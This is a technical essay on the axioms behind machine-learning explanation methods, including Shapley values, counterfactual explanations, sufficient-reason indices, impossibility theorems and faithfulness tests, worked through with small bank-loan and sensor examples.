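| Feasibility | Name values that rule this decision out | "hot", among others |

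Some of the seven conflicts arise only because "explanation" has two meanings. Feasibility requires values that the case has and Novelty requires values that it lacks, so no non-empty explanation can satisfy both. The conflict between Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity, however, is a real loss. The freezing reader still goes to the cinema if the weather turns mild, if the activity becomes climbing, or if the two change to mild and skiing. So no part of this case guarantees a different decision when it is changed, though the friend might want such a guarantee.

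### Five families of counterfactuals

Each compatible set of axioms defines a family of methods. A method satisfies the axioms in a row of the next table if and only if every explanation it returns is of the kind described in that row. The last column lists the single-value explanations for a climber in mild weather, whom the program sends to the mountain.

| Axioms | Kind of explanation | Single-value answers |
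|---|---|---|
| Coreness, Non-Triviality | Values without which no case gets this decision | none |
| Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | Values whose change always alters this decision | mild; climbing |
| Strong Validity | Values that rule the decision out in every case | hot; reading |
| Novelty, Strong Validity | The same, using only values that the case lacks | hot; reading |
| Novelty, Weak Validity | New values that alter the decision in this case | hot; freezing; reading; skiing |

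Freezing weather appears only in the last row because this climber would then go to the cinema, but a skier would go to the mountain.

Most existing methods look for the closest case with a different decision, and Amgoud and Cooper show that these methods all belong to the last family. The axioms don't determine what "closest" means, so the theorem doesn't single out one method in the family as correct. If we add Success, each method in the family corresponds to a ranking of possible changes, and any ranking is allowed if it puts changes that use new values and alter the decision ahead of all others. Users still have to decide whether they prefer few changes, small changes or changes that someone can actually make, which excludes becoming younger.

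Amgoud and Cooper think that explanations naming values to abandon suit people better, since they tend to be shorter and fewer. Their view rests on earlier cognitive science research rather than a test of their five families. Such explanations also don't always exist, as the example of the freezing reader shows.

An explanation can also guarantee an output by stating what has to stay the same. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use a function that returns 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. At $(1,0,0)$ it returns 0. Changing $x_2$ to 1 changes the output, but only if $x_1$ remains 1. Their explanation therefore has two parts, "$x_2$ becomes 1" and "$x_1$ stays 1", which together guarantee an output of 1 for any value of $x_3$. This explanation violates Novelty because it includes a value that the case already has.

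### Combining sufficient reasons into scores

A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. At $(1,0,0)$, the function above has one sufficient reason, $x_2 = 0$ together with $x_3 = 0$.

Many cases have several. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a bank that approves applicants who are over 20 and want the loan for education, and also anyone with a credit score above 700 or a balance above 50,000. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three sufficient reasons: age with purpose, credit score alone, and balance alone. Someone who sees only the first reason can't tell whether the credit score mattered. Listing every reason can be overwhelming for a large model, so Biradar and colleagues combine them into one score per feature, in three ways:

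- The *Holler-Packel index* counts the sufficient reasons that contain the feature.
- The *Deegan-Packel index* gives each reason one point and divides it equally among the reason's features.
- The *Responsibility index* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature.

The table adds a second bank, which requires a job together with either savings or a guarantor. Its applicant has all three.

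| Index | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Balance | Job | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Responsibility | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Each index has its own uniqueness theorem. The theorems for Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel share three axioms: symmetry, a score of zero for features in no sufficient reason, and a form of monotonicity. Monotonicity here means that a feature's score must not fall if the feature keeps all its sufficient reasons and gains more. The two theorems differ only in what the scores must add up to, which is the number of sufficient reasons for Deegan-Packel and the sum of their sizes for Holler-Packel, where a reason with two features adds two to the total.

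The proof resembles Young's argument for the Shapley value. Suppose savings with a job were the second applicant's only sufficient reason. By symmetry the two features get equal scores, ½ each if the total must be 1. Adding the reason that contains the guarantor doesn't change which reasons contain savings, so savings keep their ½. The guarantor gets ½ by the same reasoning. With two reasons the total must be 2, which leaves 1 for the job.

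The total required for Holler-Packel is the sum of the Holler-Packel scores, and it's hard to see why anyone would require that total without already having the index in mind. Earlier researchers had used the index as a rule of thumb called the "hit rate", which Biradar and colleagues say their theorem "theoretically justifies". But the theorem gives users little reason to prefer Holler-Packel to Deegan-Packel, because the only axiom that separates them is the one that sets the total, and that axiom is the one that needs defending. Giving one point per reason at least has a simple rationale, since each reason would have been enough for approval.

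The Responsibility index uses different axioms. Biradar and colleagues require that belonging to a smaller reason never lower a feature's score, and that a feature get a score of 1 if the only reason containing it has no other features. They also require that merging relevant features never produce a score above the sum of their separate scores.

Unlike the Shapley value, all three indices guarantee a score of zero for any feature that isn't needed in any sufficient reason for the decision. In the earlier example of a bank that approves anyone with a job or savings, the applicant's job already guaranteed approval, so these indices give the lack of savings zero, while its Shapley value was −⅛. However, finding sufficient reasons is computationally intractable for most common types of model.

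### Interactions between features

An attribution for the credit score $10a + 20b + 20ab$ has to divide the 20-point bonus between the job and the savings. An *interaction index* avoids this by also scoring groups of features. Two such indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, satisfy versions of completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity, and each has a uniqueness theorem. If we score single features and pairs, both indices give 10 to the job, 20 to the savings and 20 to the pair.

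They differ in how they handle interactions among more features than their largest reported groups contain. One example is the product $abc$, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of 0, when they again report only single features and pairs.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor requires that an interaction of all three features contribute only to the largest groups on the list, which here are the pairs. Single features therefore get 0, and each pair gets ⅓ by symmetry and completeness.

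Faith-Shap treats the scores as a simplified model that should match the real one as closely as possible. Let each feature have score $s$ and each pair score $p$. Completeness requires $3s + 3p = 1$, so $p = ⅓ - s$. The simplified model then returns $s$ when one feature is present and $2s + p = s + ⅓$ when two are present, while the real model returns 0 in both cases. With three features, Faith-Shap gives all these cases equal weight, so we minimise

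$$3s^2 + 3\left(s + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2,$$

which gives $s = -⅙$ and $p = ½$. The squared errors add up to ⅙, compared with ⅓ for the Shapley-Taylor scores.

So Faith-Shap approximates the model better, but it gives every feature a negative score even though no feature ever lowers the output. Changing the weights wouldn't remove this conflict, because the best approximation gives single features a score $s$ below 0 whenever errors on pairs count at all. An analyst has a reason to choose Faith-Shap when predicting the model from the scores, but to avoid it when reading each score as an effect in its own right.

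### Parts inside a network

Engineers can also use attribution inside a network to measure how much each number in one layer (an *activation*) contributes to an activation in the next. One argument for integrated gradients here is that it is the only method consistent under changes of coordinates.

A layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe with any set of perpendicular axes. Suppose the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the actual vector is $(1,1)$. Instead of $x_1$ and $x_2$, we could use one axis $u$ along the vector and another axis $v$ at right angles to it. In these coordinates $v$ is 0 at both ends, so the argument requires that $u$ get all the attribution. It then proceeds as follows:

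1. By Friedman's theorem, every method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance is an average of monotone path methods.
2. If a path leaves the straight line, there is a function for which it gives a positive attribution to some direction at right angles to the vector.
3. The other paths in the average can't cancel this amount, because monotone paths never give a negative one for that function.
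4. All the paths must therefore be straight, which leaves only integrated gradients.

The function $(x_2^2 - x_1^2)/2$, which equals $uv$ in the new coordinates, illustrates the second step. A path that goes right and then up assigns ½ to $v$ and −½ to $u$, although $v$ ends where it started. The straight path assigns 0 to both.

The argument inherits the gap in Friedman's theorem. Paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, so the first step fails. The third step also fails, because such paths can produce the negative amounts needed for cancellation. Adding the non-decreasing positivity axiom repairs both steps.

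The conclusion would also follow if Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn are right that the four axioms characterize averages over paths of limited length. The coordinate requirement has to hold for every function, including those that vary only in one tiny region, so movement away from the straight line would have to cancel out in every region separately. The result would then equal integrated gradients.

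Another hidden assumption is that the path stays the same when we rotate the axes. If we could recompute the path for the new axes, Baseline Shapley would also pass the test, because it gives zero to any coordinate that equals its baseline value.

Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on what the axes mean. It makes little sense when the axes are income and age, since a rotated axis would mix the two. It's more plausible inside a network, where an engineer may have no reason to prefer one set of axes. But a ReLU layer processes each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes aren't arbitrary either.

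The requirement also makes the answer for a single input trivial, because the direction that mattered is always the direction of the activation vector, whatever the network does. Proponents therefore combine attributions from many inputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness. They also have no principled choice of baseline. If they use each layer's average activation, attributions stop adding up from layer to layer, because feeding a layer's average into the next layer usually doesn't produce that layer's average.

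Sceptics object that nobody needs completeness, that no sensible method provides it, and that the slope at the baseline is irrelevant. The usual reply, that attributions have no fixed scale without completeness, is weak here because the scores used in practice already do not satisfy it. Another objection is that setting an activation to its baseline value and running the network again is a faster way to measure one interaction, though integrated gradients can be faster for measuring all the interactions between two layers.

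### Axioms that useless explanations satisfy

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes axioms for reliability. Explanations should change little when features duplicate each other, or after a slight change to the input, update to the model or shift in the data. The team measures how much explanations change in these cases (the *drift*) and computes a score of $1/(1 + \text{drift})$, so perfect reliability is 1.

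An explanation that is the same for every input and every model gets a perfect score. Random explanations can do well too. The table shows drift (lower is better) for a network trained on recordings of brain activity.

| Method | Noise in the input | Duplicated features | Successive time steps | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
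| Random scores | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |

Random scores do far worse than the other two methods on noise and duplicated features, but better on time steps and model updates. They also beat both methods on time steps in the other two datasets. These numbers may be unreliable, because one of the drift values for SHAP on another dataset is negative, which is impossible for an average distance.

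Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable explanation can be useless, and test this by training a simple model on the features that each method ranks highest. The constant explanation scored about 0 on this test, where 1 is perfect. Multiplying gradients by feature values scored 0.87, although its reliability over time was only 0.21. This result is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliability is necessary for usefulness.

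Other lists of axioms have similar loopholes. A counterfactual method that never returns an explanation satisfies all of Amgoud and Cooper's axioms except Success, because it returns nothing that could violate the other eight. Attributions that are always zero satisfy dummy, symmetry and linearity. Knowing that a method satisfies an axiom is informative only if we also know that useless methods violate it, or that the method has another property that useless methods lack.

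### What an impossibility theorem adds

Sengupta and colleagues exclude constant explanations by adding a condition called *local faithfulness*, which requires the explanation to change by at least a fixed multiple of any change in the output. They then prove that no method can satisfy both this condition and stability under small changes if the model's output jumps. Suppose a bank approves applicants with a credit score of at least 700, so the output jumps from 0 to 1 there. Stability requires nearly identical explanations for two applicants just above and just below 700, but local faithfulness requires their explanations to differ by at least a fixed amount, however close their scores are.

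Completeness leads to the same conflict. With a fixed baseline, the two applicants' attributions must have totals that differ by 1, so with $n$ features, at least one feature's attribution must differ by $1/n$ or more. SHAP values therefore can't be stable where a decision tree's output jumps. Someone who knows only that the Shapley value is the unique method with certain desirable properties would not expect this instability.

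Every uniqueness theorem implies impossibility results of this kind. If exactly one method satisfies a list of axioms and it lacks some further property, no method can satisfy all the axioms and also have that property. For example, the Banzhaf value keeps the combined share of two features fixed when they are merged, but no method can do this and also satisfy Shapley's four axioms. The mathematics is the same in both formulations, but calling the result an impossibility draws users' attention to what they give up by choosing the Shapley value rather than what they gain.

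Impossibility theorems, like uniqueness theorems, depend on the class of models. If a bank bases its decisions only on whether applicants have a job, "has a job" is true of everyone it approves and "has no job" is true of everyone it refuses. One method can then satisfy Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility for this bank. Weakening an axiom may also remove the conflict. Sengupta and colleagues suggest requiring stability only away from the jumps, or making the model smoother.

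An impossibility theorem also doesn't determine which axiom to drop. A bank that writes to rejected applicants should be able to give each of them an explanation, so it might keep Success and let explanations differ between people who got the same decision. A regulator who wants to know the bank's general policy might insist on Equivalence and accept that some decisions have no explanation of this kind.

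## What can be inferred from an attribution that satisfies the axioms

People usually consult an attribution to answer a question about the model. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on a sensitive feature, and a doctor wants to know whether a lower blood pressure would change the prediction. Premise 5, that a method satisfying the axioms is fit for its uses, is true only if attributions help answer such questions. We can check this by proof as well as by experiment. If two models get the same attribution but the question has a different answer for each, we can't determine the answer from the attribution.

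*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares patients' risk of dying. But a Shapley value can also be close to zero because effects cancel out. Suppose one criterion adds 10 to an outcome when it applies alone and subtracts 10 when a second criterion also applies. Its Shapley value is zero, although dropping it changes the outcome in both situations.

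### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone. The table gives the scores at four incomes (in thousands of dollars) under three possible models. The score changes linearly between these incomes. The applicant earns 40, and the baseline income is 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | At 20 | At 40 | At 60 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
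| B | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

With one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is the score at 40 minus the score at 0. Income therefore gets 20 points under both A and B. A raise to 60 would add 10 points under A and subtract 20 under B, so an applicant who knows only the attribution can't tell whether a raise would help. Models A and C give identical scores to everyone who earns more than 20, yet income gets 20 points under A and 0 under C. The score under C changes with income everywhere, so an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that income doesn't matter.

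The example still works if the bank adds points for other features. Linearity lets us explain each term of the sum separately. The dummy axiom gives income zero attribution for terms that don't include it, and completeness fixes income's attribution for its own term. Integrated gradients, baseline and marginal SHAP values, and the rule that adds features in one fixed order all satisfy these axioms, so they give income the same attribution, and the disputes over symmetry and the choice of path don't affect it.

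### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist at every input. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and "linear", by which they mean that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. (The usual linearity axiom gives this property only in combination with dummy and completeness.)

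The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves from its value $x_j$ by up to some distance $\delta$. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can take values further away than $\delta$, and the baseline, which may be one input or a whole distribution, puts some weight on those values.
- The class of possible models includes functions that show the behaviour in question within the distance $\delta$ and follow straight lines outside it.

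Under these conditions, no rule that uses the attribution to choose between any two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", has a better guarantee than random guessing. Neural networks with ReLU layers meet the second condition if they are large enough, because they can represent any continuous piecewise linear function. The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them but think it would need a different proof.

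For the proof, suppose we want a model that behaves like some function $g$ near $x_j$ and gives the feature an attribution of $\phi$. If the feature contributes through its own function $f_j$, completeness requires

$$\phi = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

where $X_j$ comes from the baseline. The behaviour near $x_j$ determines $g(x_j)$ but not the average. By making $f_j$ steeper or flatter outside the distance $\delta$, we can give the average any value we like, and therefore $\phi$ too. So we can build one model that rises near $x_j$ and another that falls there, both with the same attribution.

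Any rule for guessing outputs "falling" with some probability $h$ when given this attribution. It is right with probability $h$ for the falling model and $1-h$ for the rising one. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the guess were made by tossing a coin without looking at the attribution.

The theorem applies to recourse, the question of what a person should change to get a better decision, because answering it requires knowing whether higher or lower values of a feature improve the output. It also applies to spurious features. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, but an attribution of zero for the watermark doesn't guarantee that the model's output doesn't depend on it.

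"No better than guessing" describes the worst case over all models in the class. Most banks reward higher incomes, so an applicant who assumes this will usually be right, but the applicant knows this from familiarity with banks, not from the attribution. The theorem also doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about the models developers actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. They consider the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and baseline values $X$ for which the average of $X^n$ lies between ½ and 1. They conclude that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. However, their calculation also assumes that the baseline values average zero, a condition they omit from the statement of the result. Without that condition, the rate can be much lower.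 With $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.87, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. How often attributions mislead can thus depend heavily on the baseline, and for trained models it has to be measured by experiment.

### What escapes the theorem

If users know that the model is linear, they can recover each coefficient exactly by dividing the feature's attribution by the difference between its value and the baseline. Even then, the sign of the attribution alone can mislead them. Suppose a score falls by 2 points for each unit of debt, and the applicant owes 5 units against a baseline of 15. Debt gets an attribution of +20, although more debt would lower the score.

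For richer models, completeness is the main obstacle because it ties the attribution to the output at a baseline that may be far from any input the user cares about. The plain gradient, which is not complete, does distinguish A from B. At an income of 40, the score rises by half a point per thousand dollars under A and falls by one point per thousand under B.

But dropping completeness is not enough. Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for any class of models that each have a gradient at the input, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. In their proof, however, how small the changes must be depends on the model. For any fixed distance, some model is flat at the input but rises steeply within that distance. Users who rely on gradients also need to know how quickly the gradient can change.

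The most reliable way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model. A single query at an income of 60 returns 30 under A and 0 under B.

Some questions take several queries to answer. Suppose the output can't change by more than 1 per unit of a feature. An auditor wants to distinguish a model whose output stays constant when the feature increases by up to 0.05 from one whose output changes by at least 0.01 somewhere in that range. Five evenly spaced queries are always enough, because if the output has changed by 0.01 at some point between queries, the next query is less than 0.01 further on, and the output can't have returned to its starting value by then. Complete and linear methods still fail when the model's slopes are limited in this way, as Bilodeau and colleagues note.

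The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random queries give a 90% chance of detection. Detection can take far more queries if the output changes only when all ten features are near the ends of their ranges.

### How much an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a weaker standard than correctly answering a particular question. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out at least some predictions on other inputs that the output alone would leave open. The paper proves that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, marginal SHAP values rule out no such predictions.

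An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income. If all features vary continuously, other applicants drawn at random share no exact values with this one. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each of them in a tiny region and give them any scores without changing the first applicant's SHAP values. Explaining more applicants doesn't help, because the same argument works for any finite number of explanations.

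The assumption of continuous features matters because many applicants share values when features are yes-or-no, and then even one attribution can rule out models. In the credit example, attributions of 20 and 30 rule out the model $10a + 40b$, even though it also gives this applicant a score of 50.

SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows an upper limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can't fit arbitrary scores for many applicants while keeping its SHAP values unchanged. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing explanations with facts about how simple or stable the model is. They also stress that being informative is necessary but not sufficient for being useful, since an explanation passes their test even if it rules out very little.

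Similarly, gradients are uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, and informative if there are limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope changes. Completeness is therefore only part of the problem, because a short list of numbers can't determine a model the user knows almost nothing about.

### Recourse against robustness

Applicants who want to know what to change need an attribution that points toward a change that works. Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven showed in *Attribution-based Explanations That Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust* (2022) that this requirement can conflict with robustness, which here means that attributions change continuously with the input.

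For example, suppose a lender offers personal loans of up to $10,000 and business loans of $30,000 or more, but nothing in between. Applicants will change their request by at most $12,000. Someone who asks for $14,000 can get a loan only by asking for less, so the attribution should be negative. Someone who asks for $26,000 can get one only by asking for more, so it should be positive. If the attribution changes continuously between these requests, it must be zero somewhere. An applicant at that point gets no direction, even though an approved amount is at most $10,000 away.

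This argument uses neither completeness nor linearity, so choosing different axioms for dividing the output won't avoid it. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that these failures occur near inputs where the right direction switches, whereas their theorem applies at every input. The lender could accept a jump in the explanation at $20,000, where the two options are equally far away. Or it could tell applicants about both options, which would take more than one number per feature.

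### Logical relevance

Some users only want to know which features a decision depends on and don't care about directions. The computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang define this dependence using sufficient reasons, the minimal sets of features whose values fix the output. A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes the decision, and no minimal set of changes that alters the decision includes it.

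Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show that an irrelevant feature can get the largest Shapley value. Their classifier works like an alarm with an on-off switch and three sensors. It sounds if the switch is on and exactly one sensor detects movement (perhaps because several at once suggest a fault). In the case being explained, the switch is on, no sensor detects movement, and the alarm is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off. They form the only sufficient reason, so the switch is irrelevant even though it has the largest Shapley value.

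To compute the Shapley values, treat all 16 combinations of switch and sensors as equally likely and let the value of a coalition be the chance that the alarm sounds, given what we know. The chance is 3/16 if we know nothing. Learning that the switch is on has the following effect:

| When we learn about the switch | Chance before | Chance after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
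| After one quiet sensor | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| After two quiet sensors | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| After all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 11/64, or about 0.17. Completeness requires the four attributions to add up to −3/16, and symmetry requires the sensors to get equal shares, so each sensor gets about −0.12. The irrelevant switch therefore outranks every relevant feature, even though the calculation is correct.

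Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. For 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one on at least one of the 16 possible inputs. This mismatch affects at most 10% of the roughly one million function-input pairs, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in fewer than 0.2% of them. Trained classifiers are not a random sample of these functions, so the rates may differ for them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* constructs classifiers with such a mismatch for every number of features from four up, but it does not show that they are common.

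The opposite error is also possible, where the feature that determines the output gets zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, rescaled here into a credit score. Everyone with a job scores 50. People without a job score 60 if they have savings and 20 if they don't. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 45.

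For an applicant with a job and savings, the job alone guarantees a score of 50, so the savings are irrelevant. Learning about the job first raises the expected score from 45 to 50, while learning about it after the savings lowers it from 55 to 50. These changes average to zero, so the job's Shapley value is 0, but the savings get 5. Létoffé and colleagues report the same pattern for continuous models with limited slopes, so it doesn't depend on yes-or-no features or sudden jumps.

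As in the example of the bank that approved anyone with a job or savings, a defender of SHAP can reply that these numbers correctly describe how each fact shifts our expectation of the output. But many users have been led to expect that a feature with no influence on the prediction will get zero. Marques-Silva and Huang quote this promise from a 2010 paper by Strumbelj and Kononenko. The dummy axiom doesn't guarantee it for the switch, because learning the switch's value changes the expected output when we don't yet know the sensors' values.

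### A value function based on sufficient reasons

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. Later work on the same problem reached a narrower diagnosis. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the mismatches to the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula but applies it to a different game. Létoffé and colleagues define the new game as

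$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so the feature is a dummy in this game and gets zero. Adding a relevant feature does this for at least one set and never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so its attribution is positive. In the alarm example, each sensor gets ⅓ and the switch gets 0. In the credit example, the job gets 1 and the savings get 0.

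Changing the value function therefore removes the mismatch. The attributions for the old and new games both satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, so the axioms don't favour either game.

The new attributions also lose information. They always add up to 1 instead of the change in output, and none of them is negative. The applicant can't learn from the job's attribution of 1 that losing the job would raise the score from 50 to 60. If the bank increased the score of jobless people with savings from 60 to 100, the job's ordinary SHAP value would fall from 0 to −15, but its new attribution would still be 1. Létoffé and colleagues consider this insensitivity a virtue. It is one for classifiers that output labels such as "cat" and "dog", but a bank's customers care how large a score is.

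Linearity still holds for games, but it also loses much of its meaning for models, because the game for a sum of two models is no longer the sum of their games. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to the new attributions, since they aren't complete with respect to the output.

Attributions that are zero for exactly the irrelevant features can also be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider a class of Boolean circuits for which ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. An efficient method for computing such attributions on these circuits would also decide relevance efficiently, which is impossible unless P = NP.

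For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues use nuSHAP, which checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every input in the sample that shares the applicant's values for those features gets the same output. This is much faster, but it makes relevance depend on the sample. Suppose the sample is the training data and no other person in it has exactly this applicant's income, age or debts. Then each feature alone counts as sufficient, and they all get equal attributions. The same shortage of matching cases distorted the conditional attributions in the diabetes study.

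Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets and reported "essentially no correlation". That overstates the disagreement, since the average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.84, where 1 means identical top features. We should expect scores that measure different things to disagree, and the comparison doesn't show which serves users better. The team also wants researchers to reassess the main conclusions of publications that rely on SHAP. This is reasonable for conclusions based on taking a zero score as proof of irrelevance or a high rank as proof of relevance, but not for conclusions about average shifts in the expected output.

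### Suppressor variables

A *suppressor variable* is a feature that improves a model's predictions even though it is statistically unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose a faulty thermometer adds a random error to each patient's temperature, and a second sensor measures only the error. A model can predict the true temperature exactly by subtracting the error from the reading. The error is unrelated to the true temperature, but the model cannot make exact predictions without it.

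Suppose a patient has a normal temperature and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high. Relative to their averages, the reading is 2, the error is 2 and the output is 0. The baseline choice (with the averages as the baseline) and the marginal choice both attribute 2 to the reading and −2 to the error. The −2 correctly describes the model, because its output would indicate a fever without the correction. But a medical researcher who treats the attributions as a list of signs of fever would wrongly include the thermometer's error.

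The conditional choice doesn't solve this problem, although its defenders recommend it for learning about the world. Suppose true temperatures and errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Someone who knows only the reading of 2 should expect half of it to be error, so the expected output is 1. Someone who knows only the error, or knows nothing, expects 0. The Shapley values are therefore ½ for the reading and −½ for the error.

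None of this violates the dummy axiom, because the model uses the error. A method that assigned zero to the error would suit the researcher but would hide the correction from an engineer who needs to know what happens if the second sensor breaks. The −2 is misleading only if the question is about fever rather than the model.

An attribution can also be wrong simply because software returns a different number from the one the definition requires. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the feature rankings from the SHAP software with those from exact Shapley values in 3,200 cases, and the full order was correct in only 113. A better algorithm would fix those rankings, but it would not help the applicant who earns 40 decide whether to seek a raise, because the exact attribution to income is 20 under both A and B.

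## Experiments on whether axiom-based explanations are accurate and useful

Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests in 2017. Since then, some researchers have designed tests whose results are easier to interpret, and others have given attributions to people making decisions. These experiments bear on premise 1 (experiments cannot settle which method is right) and premise 5 (a method that satisfies the axioms is fit for its uses).

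When a Shapley-based explanation does badly in an experiment, the software may have estimated the Shapley value poorly. The estimate may also be accurate but unsuited to the question, or the reader may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the right number. A better algorithm can fix only the first of these problems.

### Deletion tests

The most common test deletes features from highest to lowest attribution and measures how fast the model's output falls. A steep fall suggests the method found features the model relies on. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the features back in the same order. Both tests have to put other values in place of the missing features, which can produce the unnatural inputs that worried Sundararajan and colleagues.

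Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how much damage this does. They set the weights of image networks by hand, so they knew which pixels each network used and could rank attribution methods by how well they found those pixels. They then checked whether the usual tests produced the same ranking. One version of the network ignored unfamiliar colours. The other reacted to them unpredictably, as trained networks often do. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and the true one, where 1 means perfect agreement. (Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of their attributions.)

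| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The worry from 2017 was therefore justified. When the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. But deletion reached only 0.61 even when those colours had no effect, so unnatural inputs are not the only problem.

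Some researchers retrain the model after removing the top-ranked features, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. But the retrained model may rely on different features, so the result is no longer about the model we wanted to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deletion results for text also depend on whether the tester masks words or replaces them with others, and that comparisons must use the same alterations.

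### Why measures of accuracy disagree

Two tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when both work as intended. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have both a job and savings, or both a guarantor and a house, and one applicant has all four. One explanation highlights the job and the savings, and another highlights the job and the guarantor.

A *sufficiency* test keeps only the highlighted features and checks whether the output stays the same. The job and savings are enough for approval by themselves, while the job and guarantor are not, so this test favours the explanation that highlights the job and savings. A *comprehensiveness* test removes the highlighted features and checks whether the output changes. Without the job and savings, the applicant still gets approval through the guarantor and the house. Without the job and guarantor, the bank refuses, so this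 test favours the explanation that highlights the job and guarantor. The Shapley value gives all four features ¼, so it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such reversals are possible between any two of three standard measures. The third is *infidelity*, which randomly alters the input and compares the resulting change in output with the change the attributions predict. They argue that all three measures express the same vague requirement, that an explanation should accurately reflect the model. It does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, or how to combine the results.

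US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and one bank has proposed choosing those reasons by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the choices behind this procedure but leaves others unresolved.

Such disagreements partly support premise 1, since somebody first has to decide what "right" means. But using axioms doesn't remove the need for that decision, because methods that satisfy the same axioms also contradict each other, as Gevaert and Saeys point out. Once the bank decides it wants features sufficient for approval, an experiment can show which method finds them. So premise 1 is true of the general question of which method is right, but false of most questions users have.

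### Networks with a known answer

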